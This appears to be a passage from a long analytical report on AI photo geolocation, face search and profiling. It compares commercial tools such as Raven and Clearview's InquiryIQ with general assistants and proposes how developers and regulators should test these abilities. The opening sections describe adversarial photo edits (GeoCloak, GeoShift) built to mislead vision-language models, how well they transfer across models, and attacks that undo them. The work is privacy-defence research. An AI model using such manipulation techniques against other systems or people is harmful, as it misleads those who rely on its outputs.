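A sign that covers 2% of the picture and has a relevance of 0.9 scores 0.96, while a building that covers 40% scores 0.68 even with the maximum relevance of 1. GeoCloak makes three versions of the photo by removing the highest-scoring clue, replacing it or adding a misleading one. It runs o3 on each version and keeps the one whose predicted location is farthest from the prediction for the original.

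Researchers noticed that removing a Tiffany & Co. shopfront from a photo of Columbus, Ohio, did not change a model's answer, but adding a plaque that named the Cuban writer José Martí moved the answer to Coral Gables, Florida. In a test on social-media-style photos, o3 named the right city for 28.6% of them. Blurring the top clue only reduced that to 24.0%, while GeoCloak reduced it to 9.4%. Someone who blurs a street sign before posting a photo may therefore gain much less privacy than they expect.

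Twenty volunteers judged 85.4% of photos edited with GeoCloak natural, compared with 98.1% of the originals and only 2.4% of photos edited with an earlier method that disturbs the whole picture. Wang and colleagues' ratings suggest that people notice their own method's edits less often than GeoCloak's.

The table compares results on OpenAI models that none of the groups had used to plan the edits.

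| | Wang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned with | GeoCLIP | Gemini 3 Flash | o3 |
| Tested on | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
| Street-level guesses | 19.1% to 2.3% | 17.0% to 2.5% | 13.5% to 3.1% |
| City-level guesses | 59.3% to 33.2% | 48.4% to 9.1% | 32.2% to 9.5% |
| Country-level guesses | 90.6% to 95.3% | 78.7% to 35.6% | 98.8% to 83.4% |

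Wang and Shi and their colleagues counted guesses within 1 km, 25 km and 750 km of the true location, while Xu and colleagues checked whether the model named the right street, city and country. The photos also differ, so small gaps between the columns mean little. GeoShift is clearly the strongest at hiding the wider region, as expected from a method that builds consistent evidence for a different location. Any of the three could help somebody who wants to hide their street but doesn't mind revealing their country.

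All three methods worked against models they were not tuned on. Wang and colleagues kept street-level guesses below 5% on five commercial models, and Xu and colleagues reduced city-level accuracy on all seven models that were not used to make the edits. Shi and colleagues tested only one outside model, but GeoShift cut that model's street-level guesses by about 85%, the same as for the model used to plan the edits.

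None of the groups tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 or Gemini 4, so the protection may be weaker against the best current assistants. In 65% of the cases where GeoShift failed, the attacking model had noticed that the clues conflicted. A model that knows more about places would probably notice more often. Shi and colleagues argue that the defender still has the easier job, because it needs only one plausible false location, while the attacker must find the true one. An attacker can also recover some accuracy by trying to undo the edits. One such attempt cut GPT-5's average error on a group of Wang and colleagues' protected photos from 194 km to 50 km.

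Editing one photo does not protect photos already online or those that other people post. If someone shares several photos of the same street and the software assigns each to a different city, the contradictions may reveal the edits. Shi and colleagues suggest assigning all photos from one place to the same false location.

The methods also take some effort. Wang and colleagues' version needs about two minutes per photo on a powerful gaming graphics card. GeoShift costs about six cents and takes 36 seconds, but the user must first send the private photo to Google's models. The edits also add false evidence that could mislead a fact-checker who later relies on the picture. Shi and colleagues propose a simpler alternative, an app that warns people when a photo is easy to locate and lets them decide whether to post it.

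## Have general assistants made the vendors' restrictions pointless?

General assistants have made some of the restrictions pointless. They now locate outdoor photos at least as well as the models that the Stanford group withheld, so withholding those models no longer protects many people. But restricted tools can still do things that nobody has shown a general assistant doing, such as matching a photo of a bathroom to a street address.

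### Raven and the inside of a room

Graylark Technologies renamed its GeoSpy tool Raven in April 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Спрятаться не выйдет даже в туалете*, a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes a Raven function called Find Property that searches for a particular building or room. The user uploads a photo and picks one of the cities that Raven covers. The software compares the photo with pictures of properties in that city, using details that seldom change, such as the layout, cabinets, worktops, plumbing and windows. It can match photos of a room taken from different angles and at different times.

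Raven returns a ranked list of candidate addresses, each with coordinates, a similarity score and pictures of the property. Graylark warns that the score is not the probability that an address is correct, and that a person needs to check the results. If a developer fitted the same kitchen in 40 flats, all 40 might get a high score, but at most one would be the flat in the photo. If the right flat is missing from Raven's collection, every candidate is wrong, as in a face search for someone who isn't in the gallery.

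In one of Graylark's demonstrations, Raven matched a social media photo of a washing machine and dryer to an Airbnb listing in Charlotte, North Carolina, within seconds. In another, it matched a photo of a bathroom to a holiday rental in Montecito, California. Graylark chose these examples, so they show that Raven can find a room but not how often it does. Daniel Heinen, who runs the company, has said that GeoSpy 2.0 named the right city for about nine in ten interior photos from the property site Zillow. That is impressive if true, but finding the city is much easier than finding the flat. Find Property is still in beta, and Graylark is adding cities one at a time.

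404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* reported the first confirmed police purchases, based on internal emails. The Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office had both bought access under the old name. Graylark also prepared a separate model for Miami-Dade, trained on the county. According to one sheriff's office email, early testing "shows promise for developing investigative leads".

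According to Antipov, a spokesperson for the sheriff's office said it had so far used GeoSpy in only a few cases, mostly as an experiment. The spokesperson said the tool had produced no significant breakthroughs or arrests, and that no case had depended mainly on its results. This may be of little use for judging Find Property, but it shows that a police force can buy a very precise tool and still not solve more crimes with it.

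No public test seems to compare Raven with current assistants. In Bellingcat's October test, assistants beat GeoSeer, a different commercial service. Raven probably does better on interiors, where an assistant has few clues, but only its maker's demonstrations support this. Either could do better on an ordinary street scene.

### What spreads with every new model?

An assistant that recognises Norway from the long dashes at the edge of a road is using general knowledge. Many web pages and captioned pictures contain such facts, so any large model trained on the web will probably learn them. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes photo location as an ability that emerged without task-specific training. Some developers do train for it, but the ability would keep spreading even if they stopped.

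If a bathroom in Montecito appears in only one rental listing, a model is unlikely to remember it, so software has to look it up in a collection of photos. Wang and colleagues count the need for large labelled datasets among the weaknesses of older geolocation systems. That need gives a vendor with such a collection an advantage, because a competitor can't get the collection just by training a better model.

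Locating a photo depends on both. Outdoors, general knowledge is often enough, and newer models tend to have more of it. Di Gisi and colleagues collected 100 photos that had never appeared online, nearly all from Europe, and asked nine models where each was taken. Gemini 2.0 Flash named the correct city or spot 39% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 51%, and Gemini 3 Pro, a larger and newer model, 66%. But the paper's percentages are all consistent with a total of 41 photos rather than 100, so the two Flash models may differ by only five photos. Kimi K3, the downloadable model that came close to Opus 5, is better evidence that the ability spreads.

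The collection matters more for indoor photos. A hotel logo or a view from the window may still be enough for an assistant to locate the photo, but a plain white kitchen usually won't be.

Naming a stranger from a photo depends almost entirely on having a collection of face images to search, which a new model doesn't provide. Government agencies therefore still pay for access to Clearview's collection. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* lists a $225,000 contract from February 2026 that gives US Customs and Border Protection access to more than 60 billion images. Biometric Update reported the same month that the US Army's special forces had renewed their Clearview contract. Subscriptions to an assistant would have cost these agencies far less, but an assistant can't search Clearview's images.

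Profiling again depends on both the model's ability and its access to data, since any capable model can analyse someone's posts but none can search driving records or the protected parts of credit files.

Clearview has tried combining its collection with general models in a prototype, InquiryIQ, which starts with an ordinary search of that collection. *Оруэлл о таком даже не подозревал* (Antipov, 2026) describes the next steps, based on interface code that Clearview's login page sent to visitors' browsers. An AI agent searches the web, opens pages and runs face recognition on the pictures it finds. It then arranges possible addresses, phone numbers, employers, arrests and associates in a "Candidate Graph" of people and their connections.

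Developers could choose language models from xAI or Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several companies. A general assistant could do much of the searching and reading, but it doesn't have Clearview's face matching. The code doesn't show how well the prototype works. The interface warns that accounts and arrest records may be wrong, and officers must confirm that they have checked a finding independently before adding it to a profile. Clearview says that no police officer has used InquiryIQ and that it isn't preparing to release the current version.

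Other companies may be able to build collections like the vendors'. Graylark's demonstrations matched pictures on Airbnb, Vrbo and Zillow, which anyone can view. Airbnb says it doesn't work with Graylark, and both Airbnb and Zillow prohibit automated copying. Graylark hasn't disclosed all of its sources, but if its pictures came from such sites, another company could collect them too. A small company can also run a face gallery. *'Too dangerous'* (Allyn, 2023) reported that PimEyes had about 12 employees.

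Web search also blurs the distinction. Shi and colleagues note that models with search tools can use outside knowledge as they reason. An assistant can already open a rental listing and view its photos, but checking every listing in a large city would be slow and expensive. If someone built a good image search for property photos and connected it to an assistant, Raven's advantage indoors could shrink quickly, even if the model itself didn't improve.

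### The case that assistants undercut the restrictions

A vendor's refusal protects a victim only if the person it turns away can't get the same result elsewhere. For outdoor photos, that person can now often use a general assistant instead. GeoSpy closed its free version in January 2025, and by April ChatGPT users were sharing photos that o3 had located. The Stanford group's decision has also lost most of its effect, though it may have given other researchers some time to consider the risks.

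The tests show that assistants can replace some specialist tools, but they don't show whether people whom vendors turned away have switched to assistants. The members of GeoSpy's Discord server who asked for help finding women may have turned to ChatGPT, used another geolocation site, or given up. People outside those companies would have difficulty finding out.

General assistants could also weaken a vendor's reasons for restricting access. Vetting customers takes staff time and loses sales. A company may accept that cost if it believes vetting keeps a dangerous tool from stalkers, but it may be less willing to if stalkers can use a free assistant instead.

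GeoSpy's history doesn't support this prediction, although it is a reasonable one given the incentives. Graylark still had a tier for hobbyists in April 2025 but now sells Raven only to vetted government, police and corporate customers. Access narrowed as the assistants improved. One possible reason is that few hobbyists would pay for a city-level answer that ChatGPT gave them anyway, but that is a guess, and the company's growing police business explains the change at least as well.

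The argument also applies mainly to photo location, because vendors of face recognition and profiling are less free to relax their rules. According to the ACLU, Clearview used to offer its database even to wealthy individuals, but the Illinois court order binds it no matter how many competitors appear. Federal statutes bind sellers of driving records in the same way.

OpenAI has openly planned for this kind of pressure. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said in April 2025 that the company "may adjust" its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to avoid meaningfully increasing the risk of severe harm. The policy shows that a competitor's conduct can affect a company's standards, but it isn't evidence that Graylark or Clearview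 has relaxed a rule for this reason.

Vendors might instead respond by selling stronger products, such as tools that find the address where an assistant can find only the neighbourhood. Raven's interior search and Clearview's prototype both look like such responses. The move towards stronger products is well documented, but it is much less clear that assistants caused it. Heinen was already calling GeoSpy's police models "the real work" in September 2024, months before o3 came out, and S2T was advertising face recognition together with automated text analysis by early 2022.

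Clearview gives a simpler reason for building InquiryIQ. Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts* reports that the company calls it an "analyst assistant" meant to reduce repetitive research. Better language models made such a product practical, so they probably contributed to InquiryIQ, though more as a component of it than as competition for Clearview.

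The prediction that competition would eventually force large companies to release face search has not held up well. Allyn attributed it in 2023 to technology analysts, who pointed to chatbots, which the large companies had kept in their laboratories until OpenAI released ChatGPT. In mid-2025, ChatGPT and Claude still declined to name even Barack Obama from a photo, although PimEyes had offered face search to the public for years. The threat of lawsuits over faceprints may have outweighed the commercial pressure.

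### Why the restrictions may still matter

Defenders of the assistants can reply that open tools already existed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes judging models that anyone can download by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of existing technology, and the same approach suits general assistants. Its first steps are to establish how much misuse is already possible and how well existing defences work.

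By this standard, assistants add little to the danger from face search, which PimEyes does far better, or from a stalker who already knows the target's name. They add more to the danger from photo location, because the free GeoSpy could place photos only to about city level. They probably add the most to the danger that someone will identify the person behind an anonymous account.

But this reply is a better defense of the assistants than of the restrictions. If a rejected customer could always use an open tool, the restrictions were already weak before ChatGPT, and their remaining value must come from limiting access to capabilities the open tools lack.

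Precision is one advantage Raven may still have over general assistants. An assistant that comes within 1 km may leave thousands of homes to check, while Raven may return a particular flat. A man looking for his former partner might not need that precision if he knows what her house looks like, but he would if she had moved to a large apartment building and posted only a picture of her new kitchen. She would then have a strong interest in keeping Raven away from the public, even though assistants can locate photos of the street outside.

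Friction may also deter casual abuse. Someone angry for an evening might upload a photo to an app already on their phone but wouldn't make up a police agency to get past Graylark's checks. Even a subscription fee or a refusal might make some people stop. A determined stalker would keep trying, but not everyone tempted to look for somebody is that determined. Gulf News cites privacy experts who fear that InquiryIQ would remove similar friction from police work.

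This is plausible, but nobody has measured how many people give up at each obstacle. In a rare figure from an open tool, PimEyes' chief executive, Giorgi Gobronidze, told Allyn that the site's detection tools had intercepted only a few hundred cases of misuse, such as stalking or searching for children. He took this as a sign that people have exaggerated the problem. But the count leaves out any misuse the site failed to detect, and a person searching for a stranger can look just like one searching for themselves. Even PimEyes saw some value in restrictions. It blocked access in 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, for fear that their governments would use it against protesters.

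Vetting customers doesn't protect people who mainly fear the approved customers. 404 Media reported that Heinen shared a video, focused on Los Angeles, showing how GeoSpy could be used in relation to undocumented immigrants in "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with federal immigration authorities. For immigrants there, selling the tool only to the authorities may be the worst arrangement, because it helps the authorities find them while denying access to journalists who might check how the authorities use it.

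### Who benefits from open access?

Journalists gain the most from open photo location. Most newsrooms can't buy a police product, but with an assistant they can get a first guess at where a video of an air strike was filmed, then compare it with satellite images. Di Gisi and colleagues also mention using photo location to expose old or altered pictures that people pass off as evidence of a current event. A reporter could find out before publishing, for example, that a supposed photo of today's bombing shows a different city.

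Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, sees assistants as faster tools for the same job. Willison (2025) quotes him comparing the change to "the difference between a hand whisk and an electric whisk". He said the models had improved dramatically since Bellingcat tested them in 2023, but that people still had to check the result.

That describes a trained investigator's experience well, but an untrained user's less well. Someone who could not locate a photo before can now do it, rather than just do it faster, and often does it without the checking that Higgins takes for granted.

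A model's answers need checking because it can be badly wrong even about a photo full of clues. Di Gisi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a picture of Marzamemi, a fishing village in Sicily, with two sets of instructions. With the first, it relied on the palm trees, an arched building and the warm light, and placed the photo in Tyre, Lebanon. With the second, it mistook a red building on a small island for a Greek chapel and answered Crete. A reporter covering a war in Lebanon could have found the first answer convincing.

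Heinen is less impressed with general models. He told Silverman in August 2025 that using one for geolocation was "like using a chainsaw to do surgery versus a scalpel". He sells a specialist tool, so he has an interest in the comparison. It probably holds for Raven's interior matching. For street scenes it was already doubtful, and it has become harder to defend as assistants have improved over the past year and more. Many users also don't need a specialist tool's precision, since naming the right town is enough to expose a misleading photo.

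Emergency services could use the same ability to locate people who post pictures of a flood or wildfire. Di Gisi and colleagues describe other researchers' system, which combines a language model's reasoning with online maps to locate disaster posts. Open access would let volunteers and small local teams do this without buying a specialist product. But they would have little time to verify an answer, and a wrong one could send rescuers away from the people who need them.

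Blind people benefit mainly from having their surroundings described. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025) explains that earlier services relied on other people, including Aira's employees, Be My Eyes' volunteers and VizWiz's paid workers. Users' photos might include a prescription, a pregnancy test or an address. An AI can describe these without a stranger seeing them, although the photo still goes to a company. Reading out a street sign to someone standing beside it poses little risk to anyone else.

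Naming faces would help blind users too, but would do more harm to other people. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told Allyn that governments and companies use such benefits as a pretext for expanding their power and profits. His criticism is too broad, because the blind testers of Be My Eyes had practical reasons for wanting the feature. But a phone could help them recognise friends who had agreed to be identified by checking a small private gallery of photos, without searching the faces of billions of strangers.

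Raven's most obvious benefit requires little public access. Graylark promotes it for investigating human trafficking, where a photo of an unknown room may be the only lead. The police can use it for that without the public having it, although a journalist investigating traffickers wouldn't have access either. Restricting address-level searches therefore gives up much less benefit than restricting ordinary photo location would.

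## Who tests for these abilities, and who should?

Nobody has a clear duty to measure how well a new assistant can work out where photos were taken, recognise faces or profile people before the public gets it. Developers are best placed to do this. But when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the model's safety report contained no test of photo location, and users discovered the ability within a day. Most of the evidence since then has come from outsiders, who usually can't test a model until it is on sale.

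### The release of o3

OpenAI published a 33-page system card with o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Much of it covers the three dangers the company tracks under its Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

The testing in those areas was thorough. Nineteen scientists with PhDs took one biology test to provide a human score for comparison with the models. Testers also spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biology answers from the models, and OpenAI used those answers to check a program that blocks them. Several outside organisations had early access. The US AI Safety Institute tested cyber and biological capabilities, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tested chemistry, autonomy and some of the safeguards. METR, a research non-profit, spent 15 days testing autonomy. Apollo Research looked for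 deception, and the security firm Pattern Labs tested hacking.

The card lists no outside tester for privacy. OpenAI tested privacy mainly by checking whether the models refused requests to identify a person in a photo and requests for sensitive personal data. On the personal-data requests, o3 scored a perfect 1.00 in the standard test, but the harder "challenge" version had no personal-data category.

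Another test covered what OpenAI calls ungrounded inference, which means drawing a conclusion that the photo can't support, such as which of two people is more dangerous or what job a woman has. The models were supposed to refuse these questions too. Working out a location from road markings and shop signs is grounded inference, because the evidence is in the photo, so this test couldn't detect the ability that users soon discovered.

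OpenAI also had outside testers look for unsafe answers in conversations that included images. They compared responses from several anonymous models and chose the least safe. Some testers may have asked where a photo was taken, but OpenAI published only an overall ranking of how safe the models seemed.

BGR (2025) had described the location trend by the afternoon of 17 April. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3 a picture of a beach, and it correctly identified Marina State Beach in California, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*.

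PetaPixel staff tested ChatGPT on eight of their own pictures for *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025). ChatGPT recognised a hockey arena in Maine from shirts and advertisements, and correctly suggested that a view of Medellín came from a cable car. PetaPixel counted five of the eight answers as correct, including one in Athens that was a mile off and that it had marked "almost" right. It marked an answer in Prague wrong, although the true spot was a 12-minute walk away. Quick trials like this can reveal an ability but are a poor way to measure it.

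OpenAI said in a statement to the technology site TechCrunch that it trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, had safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and monitored for abuse of its privacy policies. The statement, which PetaPixel reprinted, mentioned locations only as a benefit in emergency response and gave no figure for the models' accuracy.

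OpenAI must have been at least partly aware of the issue, since its 2023 system card for GPT-4's image feature listed geolocation as a privacy concern. It may have tested o3's ability without publishing the results. Location may have received so little attention because of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The version in force that April defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from a stalker finding one victim falls far below that threshold, and the framework has no obvious way to add up thousands of separate cases.

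### What have developers measured since?

OpenAI reports even less about personal data in its later system cards. The GPT-5.2 card still listed "personal data" as a category of challenging requests, and the reasoning version of the model scored 0.966 on it. Personal data isn't among the nine categories in the main refusal table of the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI may have moved those requests to another category, but readers can no longer follow the score from one model to the next.

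The image tests in that card and in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure how often the model responds safely to requests that combine text and pictures and break OpenAI's rules. They can't show how accurately a model locates photos, because asking where a photo was taken doesn't usually break any rule. The Astra card begins with a seven-point summary of the most important safety findings, which covers hacking, attempts to get around safeguards and misbehaviour by the model, but not photo location.

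OpenAI could use a method it already has to estimate how often ChatGPT users ask where a photo was taken, and how many of those photos show a stranger or a home. Before releasing GPT-5.5, the company took a representative set of ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had the new model write the last answer in each. It then estimated that about 0.056% of the model's answers might break the harassment policy. Applied to photo requests, the method wouldn't reveal what users intended.

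Google DeepMind also focuses on large-scale dangers. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that resist control, but none for locating or identifying people.

Anthropic went further in September 2026, when it published accuracy figures for locating photos, locating people from their tweets and linking accounts. It wrote that such capabilities may affect how models "should be trained, safeguarded, and released". But Fable 5, a model closely related to the one tested, had already been on sale for about three months.

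| Ability | OpenAI's o3 card, April 2025 | Anthropic's tests, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locating a photo | Not covered | Accuracy measured |
| Locating a person from their posts | Not covered | Accuracy measured |
| Linking accounts | Not covered | Accuracy measured on invented accounts |
| Naming a person from a photo | Refusals only | Not covered |
| Giving out sensitive personal data | Refusals only | Not covered |
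| Recalling public facts about people | Accuracy measured, as a test of truthfulness | Not covered |

The last row refers to PersonQA, a set of questions about people with publicly available answers. OpenAI found that o3's accuracy was 59%, up from 47% for the older o1, but that o3 also gave made-up answers more often. OpenAI used PersonQA to study false statements, but the accuracy score is also relevant to profiling, since a model that can correctly answer more questions about people can help compile files on them. The test doesn't measure how well the model answers questions about private individuals.

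The published tests are least informative about face recognition, because they measure only refusals. If a later update made a model refuse less often, nobody outside the company would know how many people it could name.

### Does any law require a test?

European law restricts face databases more clearly than it restricts working out where a photo was taken. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping facial images from the internet or security camera footage. Clearview built its gallery in much this way. The ban doesn't cover inferred location, because a collection of street or kitchen photos isn't a face recognition database. It also doesn't require anyone to test a model.

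Another part of the act does require companies to test general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" and to reduce that risk. The EU's code of practice for such models, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, names four risks that every signatory must assess, and neither photo location nor profiling is among them. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

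Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Privacy is a fundamental right in the EU, so a company could, and perhaps should, assess photo location as one of these risks. But the act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company could argue that photo location doesn't qualify, because weaker models can do it too. If regulators accepted that argument, companies could skip testing for an ability because it had become widespread.

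The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the closest thing to an existing duty to test for these abilities. An organisation must carry out a data-protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people, especially with new technology. The assessment must describe the processing, the risks and the measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the data-protection authority before it starts processing.

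The GDPR covers inferred location. Its definition of profiling includes using personal data to analyse or predict a person's "location or movements", whether the information comes from GPS or from a church in the background of a photo. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, which may include sorting holiday photos, but according to its preamble, it still applies to companies that provide the means for such activities.

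Even so, a company could complete an assessment without measuring its model's accuracy, because the regulation requires it to assess risks but doesn't prescribe a test. The regulation also doesn't require publication, so developers may have considered photo location in assessments they haven't published.

The United States relies mostly on voluntary arrangements. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers location. The government's published work on GPT-5.5, two months before the order, dealt with biology and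 cybersecurity.

### Who could do the testing?

Five kinds of organisation could test for these abilities, and each lacks something.

| | Access | Skill | Conflict of interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Every version, before release and without safeguards | Getting the best performance from their own models | They sell the models |
| Government institutes | Early versions, by agreement with the developer | Mainly biology, cybersecurity and autonomy | Police and spies in the same government use such tools |
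| Data-protection authorities | Legal power to demand information | Privacy law more than model testing | Few commercial ties, but they depend on public budgets |
| Universities | Usually only products already on sale | Designing tests and analysing the results | They need publishable findings and outside funding |
| Investigators such as Bellingcat | Products on sale, and their own photos | Verifying where a photo was taken | They use assistants and benefit from open access |

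Developers have to be involved because nobody else can reliably test a closed model before release. They also have reasons to present the results selectively, because a worrying result could delay a product and an impressive one could advertise it. Anthropic's "approaching superhuman" claim, which Bellingcat disputed, could do both because it is both a warning and praise for the models.

Government institutes can get the kind of access that a location test needs. For biology tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, a version representative of the one it planned to launch and another that refused less often. But CAISI examined scenarios relevant to national security, and it may not count a stalker looking for a former partner among them. An institute may also find it awkward to call an ability dangerous while the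 same government's border agency pays for Clearview.

The British institute has drawn on outside expertise by funding a project on the privacy risks of photo location by the University of Southampton, University College London, Queensland University of Technology and Privacy International. The project's 2025 paper, *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models, without access to their inner workings, on four sets of images. Privacy International published its own report on 25 February 2026, ten months after o3's release, by which time millions of people could have used the ability being studied.

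Data-protection authorities could require developers to test for these abilities. Their fines have had little effect on Clearview, but OpenAI and Google have customers and offices in Europe and can't ignore regulators so easily. After the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. An authority could ask to see how a developer assessed photo location, and ask for a test if the assessment contained no measurements. The authority would probably need outside help to judge the test.

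Universities and investigators can work without a developer's permission, which makes them useful critics. University researchers have run most of the published tests, but they rarely get a model without its safeguards, and academic publishing is slow. Bellingcat can produce results within weeks and knows how to check a location. It also has an interest in keeping these tools available because its own researchers use them, but its criticism of Anthropic's claim suggests that it doesn't support them uncritically.

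Privacy International calls for "harmonised approaches to risk assessment, mitigation, and governance". A common approach would at least stop each developer from choosing its own test photos and scores. The group also warns that social media platforms could make money from locations they infer from users' pictures. A test of what one user can do with an assistant wouldn't cover this, because a platform could process millions of photos without anyone asking a question. Privacy International campaigns against surveillance, so it is likely to emphasise the dangers, but its case for common standards doesn't depend on how large they are.

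A sensible division of labour would give each organisation the part it does best. Developers would run the tests before release and pay for them. Investigators and university researchers would design them and collect the photos. A government institute would keep the photos secret and repeat some of the tests on a version of the assistant without safeguards. Data-protection authorities would receive the results as part of an impact assessment and could demand changes. Publishing the main figures would let outsiders challenge a government that played down an ability its own police wanted to use.

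A foreign developer of an open-weight model might refuse to take part in this arrangement. The institute could still download the model after its release, test it, and warn people what anyone can now do.

### Would testing be impractical or dangerous?

A general assistant can do part of the work of most professions, so no developer could test for everything. But testers can concentrate on abilities that specialist vendors sell only to approved buyers, or that depend on legally protected data. If a company vets people before letting them search for faces, that is a good reason to check whether a new assistant will run the same searches for people who haven't been vetted. Photo location, face search and personal files all meet this standard.

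Photo location is also cheap to score, because a computer only has to calculate the distance between the guess and the true location. Biology tests often need scientists to write questions and judge answers. For example, 19 PhD scientists helped test one model's knowledge of laboratory procedures. A developer that runs such tests could add a location test using a few thousand holiday photos at little extra cost.

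A list based on existing products would miss abilities that no vendor sells yet, so developers also need testers who are free to explore. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5. Such a group could easily include a few private investigators, GeoGuessr players and people who help stalking victims. One of them would probably have found o3's ability to locate photos in an afternoon, as ordinary users did.

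Developers can also correct an omission after release. OpenAI updated its Astra card on three dates in September 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists addenda for later versions. The company could therefore add a location test after users discovered the ability.

The other worry is that publishing results helps stalkers choose a model. This is a real drawback, especially with open-weight models. Somebody could take Anthropic's figures for Kimi K3, for example, as a reason to use a model that nobody monitors.

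However, secrecy wouldn't have kept o3's ability hidden for long, because users were sharing their successes within a day, without any figures from OpenAI. Secrecy could have harmed the people who posted pictures without realising what they revealed. Privacy International writes that most people are unaware that widely available AI tools can locate their photos.

Developers can reduce the risk by publishing a model's success rate but not the instructions that worked best. They can also hold back the details until they have strengthened the safeguards. Anthropic has shown similar caution about testing how well models with unrestricted web search can locate people from their posts. That caution makes sense for experiments on people who haven't agreed to take part, but it is a weaker reason not to test volunteers.

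### What would an adequate test involve?

A good test would start with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Results from the public version reflect both the model's abilities and its refusals, and outsiders can't easily separate the two. GPT-4o, for example, gave no usable answer for most of the DoxBench photos, so its score there doesn't show how many it could have located.

The tester should also turn on the tools that users have. Anthropic tested photo location without tools, although many assistants can search the web and zoom in on photos. *GEO-Detective* (2026) describes an AI agent that adapts its strategy to the photo's difficulty and can use reverse image search, which ordinary users can also do by hand.

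A biology test in the o3 card shows how much these two choices can matter. The median expert scored 42%, and the only OpenAI model tested that did better was a version of o3 that could browse the web and had not been trained to refuse. If OpenAI had tested only versions with safeguards or without browsing, it would have concluded that every model was below the median expert.

Four runs on the same photos would separate the effects:

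| | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools off | What the model itself can work out | How often refusals prevent that |
| Tools on | The most a determined user might achieve | What a typical user gets |

A model with web search may find a test's answer online without doing the work that the test is meant to measure, a problem OpenAI calls contamination. With photo location, finding a matching street on a map is a legitimate part of the work, but finding the original photo with its caption isn't. Testers can avoid contamination, as Bellingcat did, by using photos that have never been online.

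The photos should show places where people live and spend their time, such as back gardens, bus stops, bedrooms and the view from a kitchen window. This choice greatly affects the results. The models in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* did poorly on generic street-level images but reached 61% accuracy on pictures that resembled social media posts. Volunteers could supply photos of their own homes if they agreed to let a company's computers process them.

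The number of photos determines how precise the result is. If a model places a share p of n photos within 1 km, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that succeeds on 20% of photos, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points with Bellingcat's 52 photos, 3.5 points with 500 and 2.5 points with 1,000. A test that reports streets, homes and interiors separately would so need about 1,000 photos of each. Three hundred volunteers could provide all 3,000 by taking ten each. The institute would have to replace the photos regularly, because a company could keep copies of any that pass through its systems and later train a model on them.

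People should try to locate the same photos as the model, a comparison Anthropic's test lacked. Experienced investigators with maps and plenty of time would show how close a model comes to the best human work. At half an hour each, 200 photos would take them 100 hours, a tenth of the time OpenAI's testers spent on dangerous biology answers. Ordinary people would show what a typical user could do alone. The project behind *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* has a public game in which people compete against AI, and a similar game could collect guesses cheaply. The existing game uses GeoGuessr's scoring, though, which gives almost the same score for finding the right town as for finding the right street.

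Testers should randomly give some of the ordinary people an assistant and the others only a normal search engine. The difference between the groups' results would show how much the assistant adds. That is more relevant to stalking than whether a model can beat a champion, because an assistant that is good at geography could help a stalker who isn't.

The test should also include a restricted tool. Without one, nobody can tell whether an assistant has caught up with Raven or is still far behind it indoors. Graylark might not agree to a comparison that could embarrass it, but a police force with a licence could run the photos for a government institute if its contract allows. Similar tests could cover the other two abilities. Volunteers who aren't famous could provide photos of their faces and a small gallery to search, with Clearview or another specialist system for comparison. Other volunteers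 could let a model try to link their real accounts, instead of the artificial posts used in Anthropic's test.

Finally, the developer should decide in advance what result would lead it to act. Otherwise it could explain away almost any figure once it had a product ready to sell. For one set of biochemistry tests, OpenAI decided beforehand that a 30% jump in score between models would need further investigation. A developer could set a similar limit for the share of homes that a model locates within 1 km, and delay the release or make the model's answers less precise if the result exceeds it.
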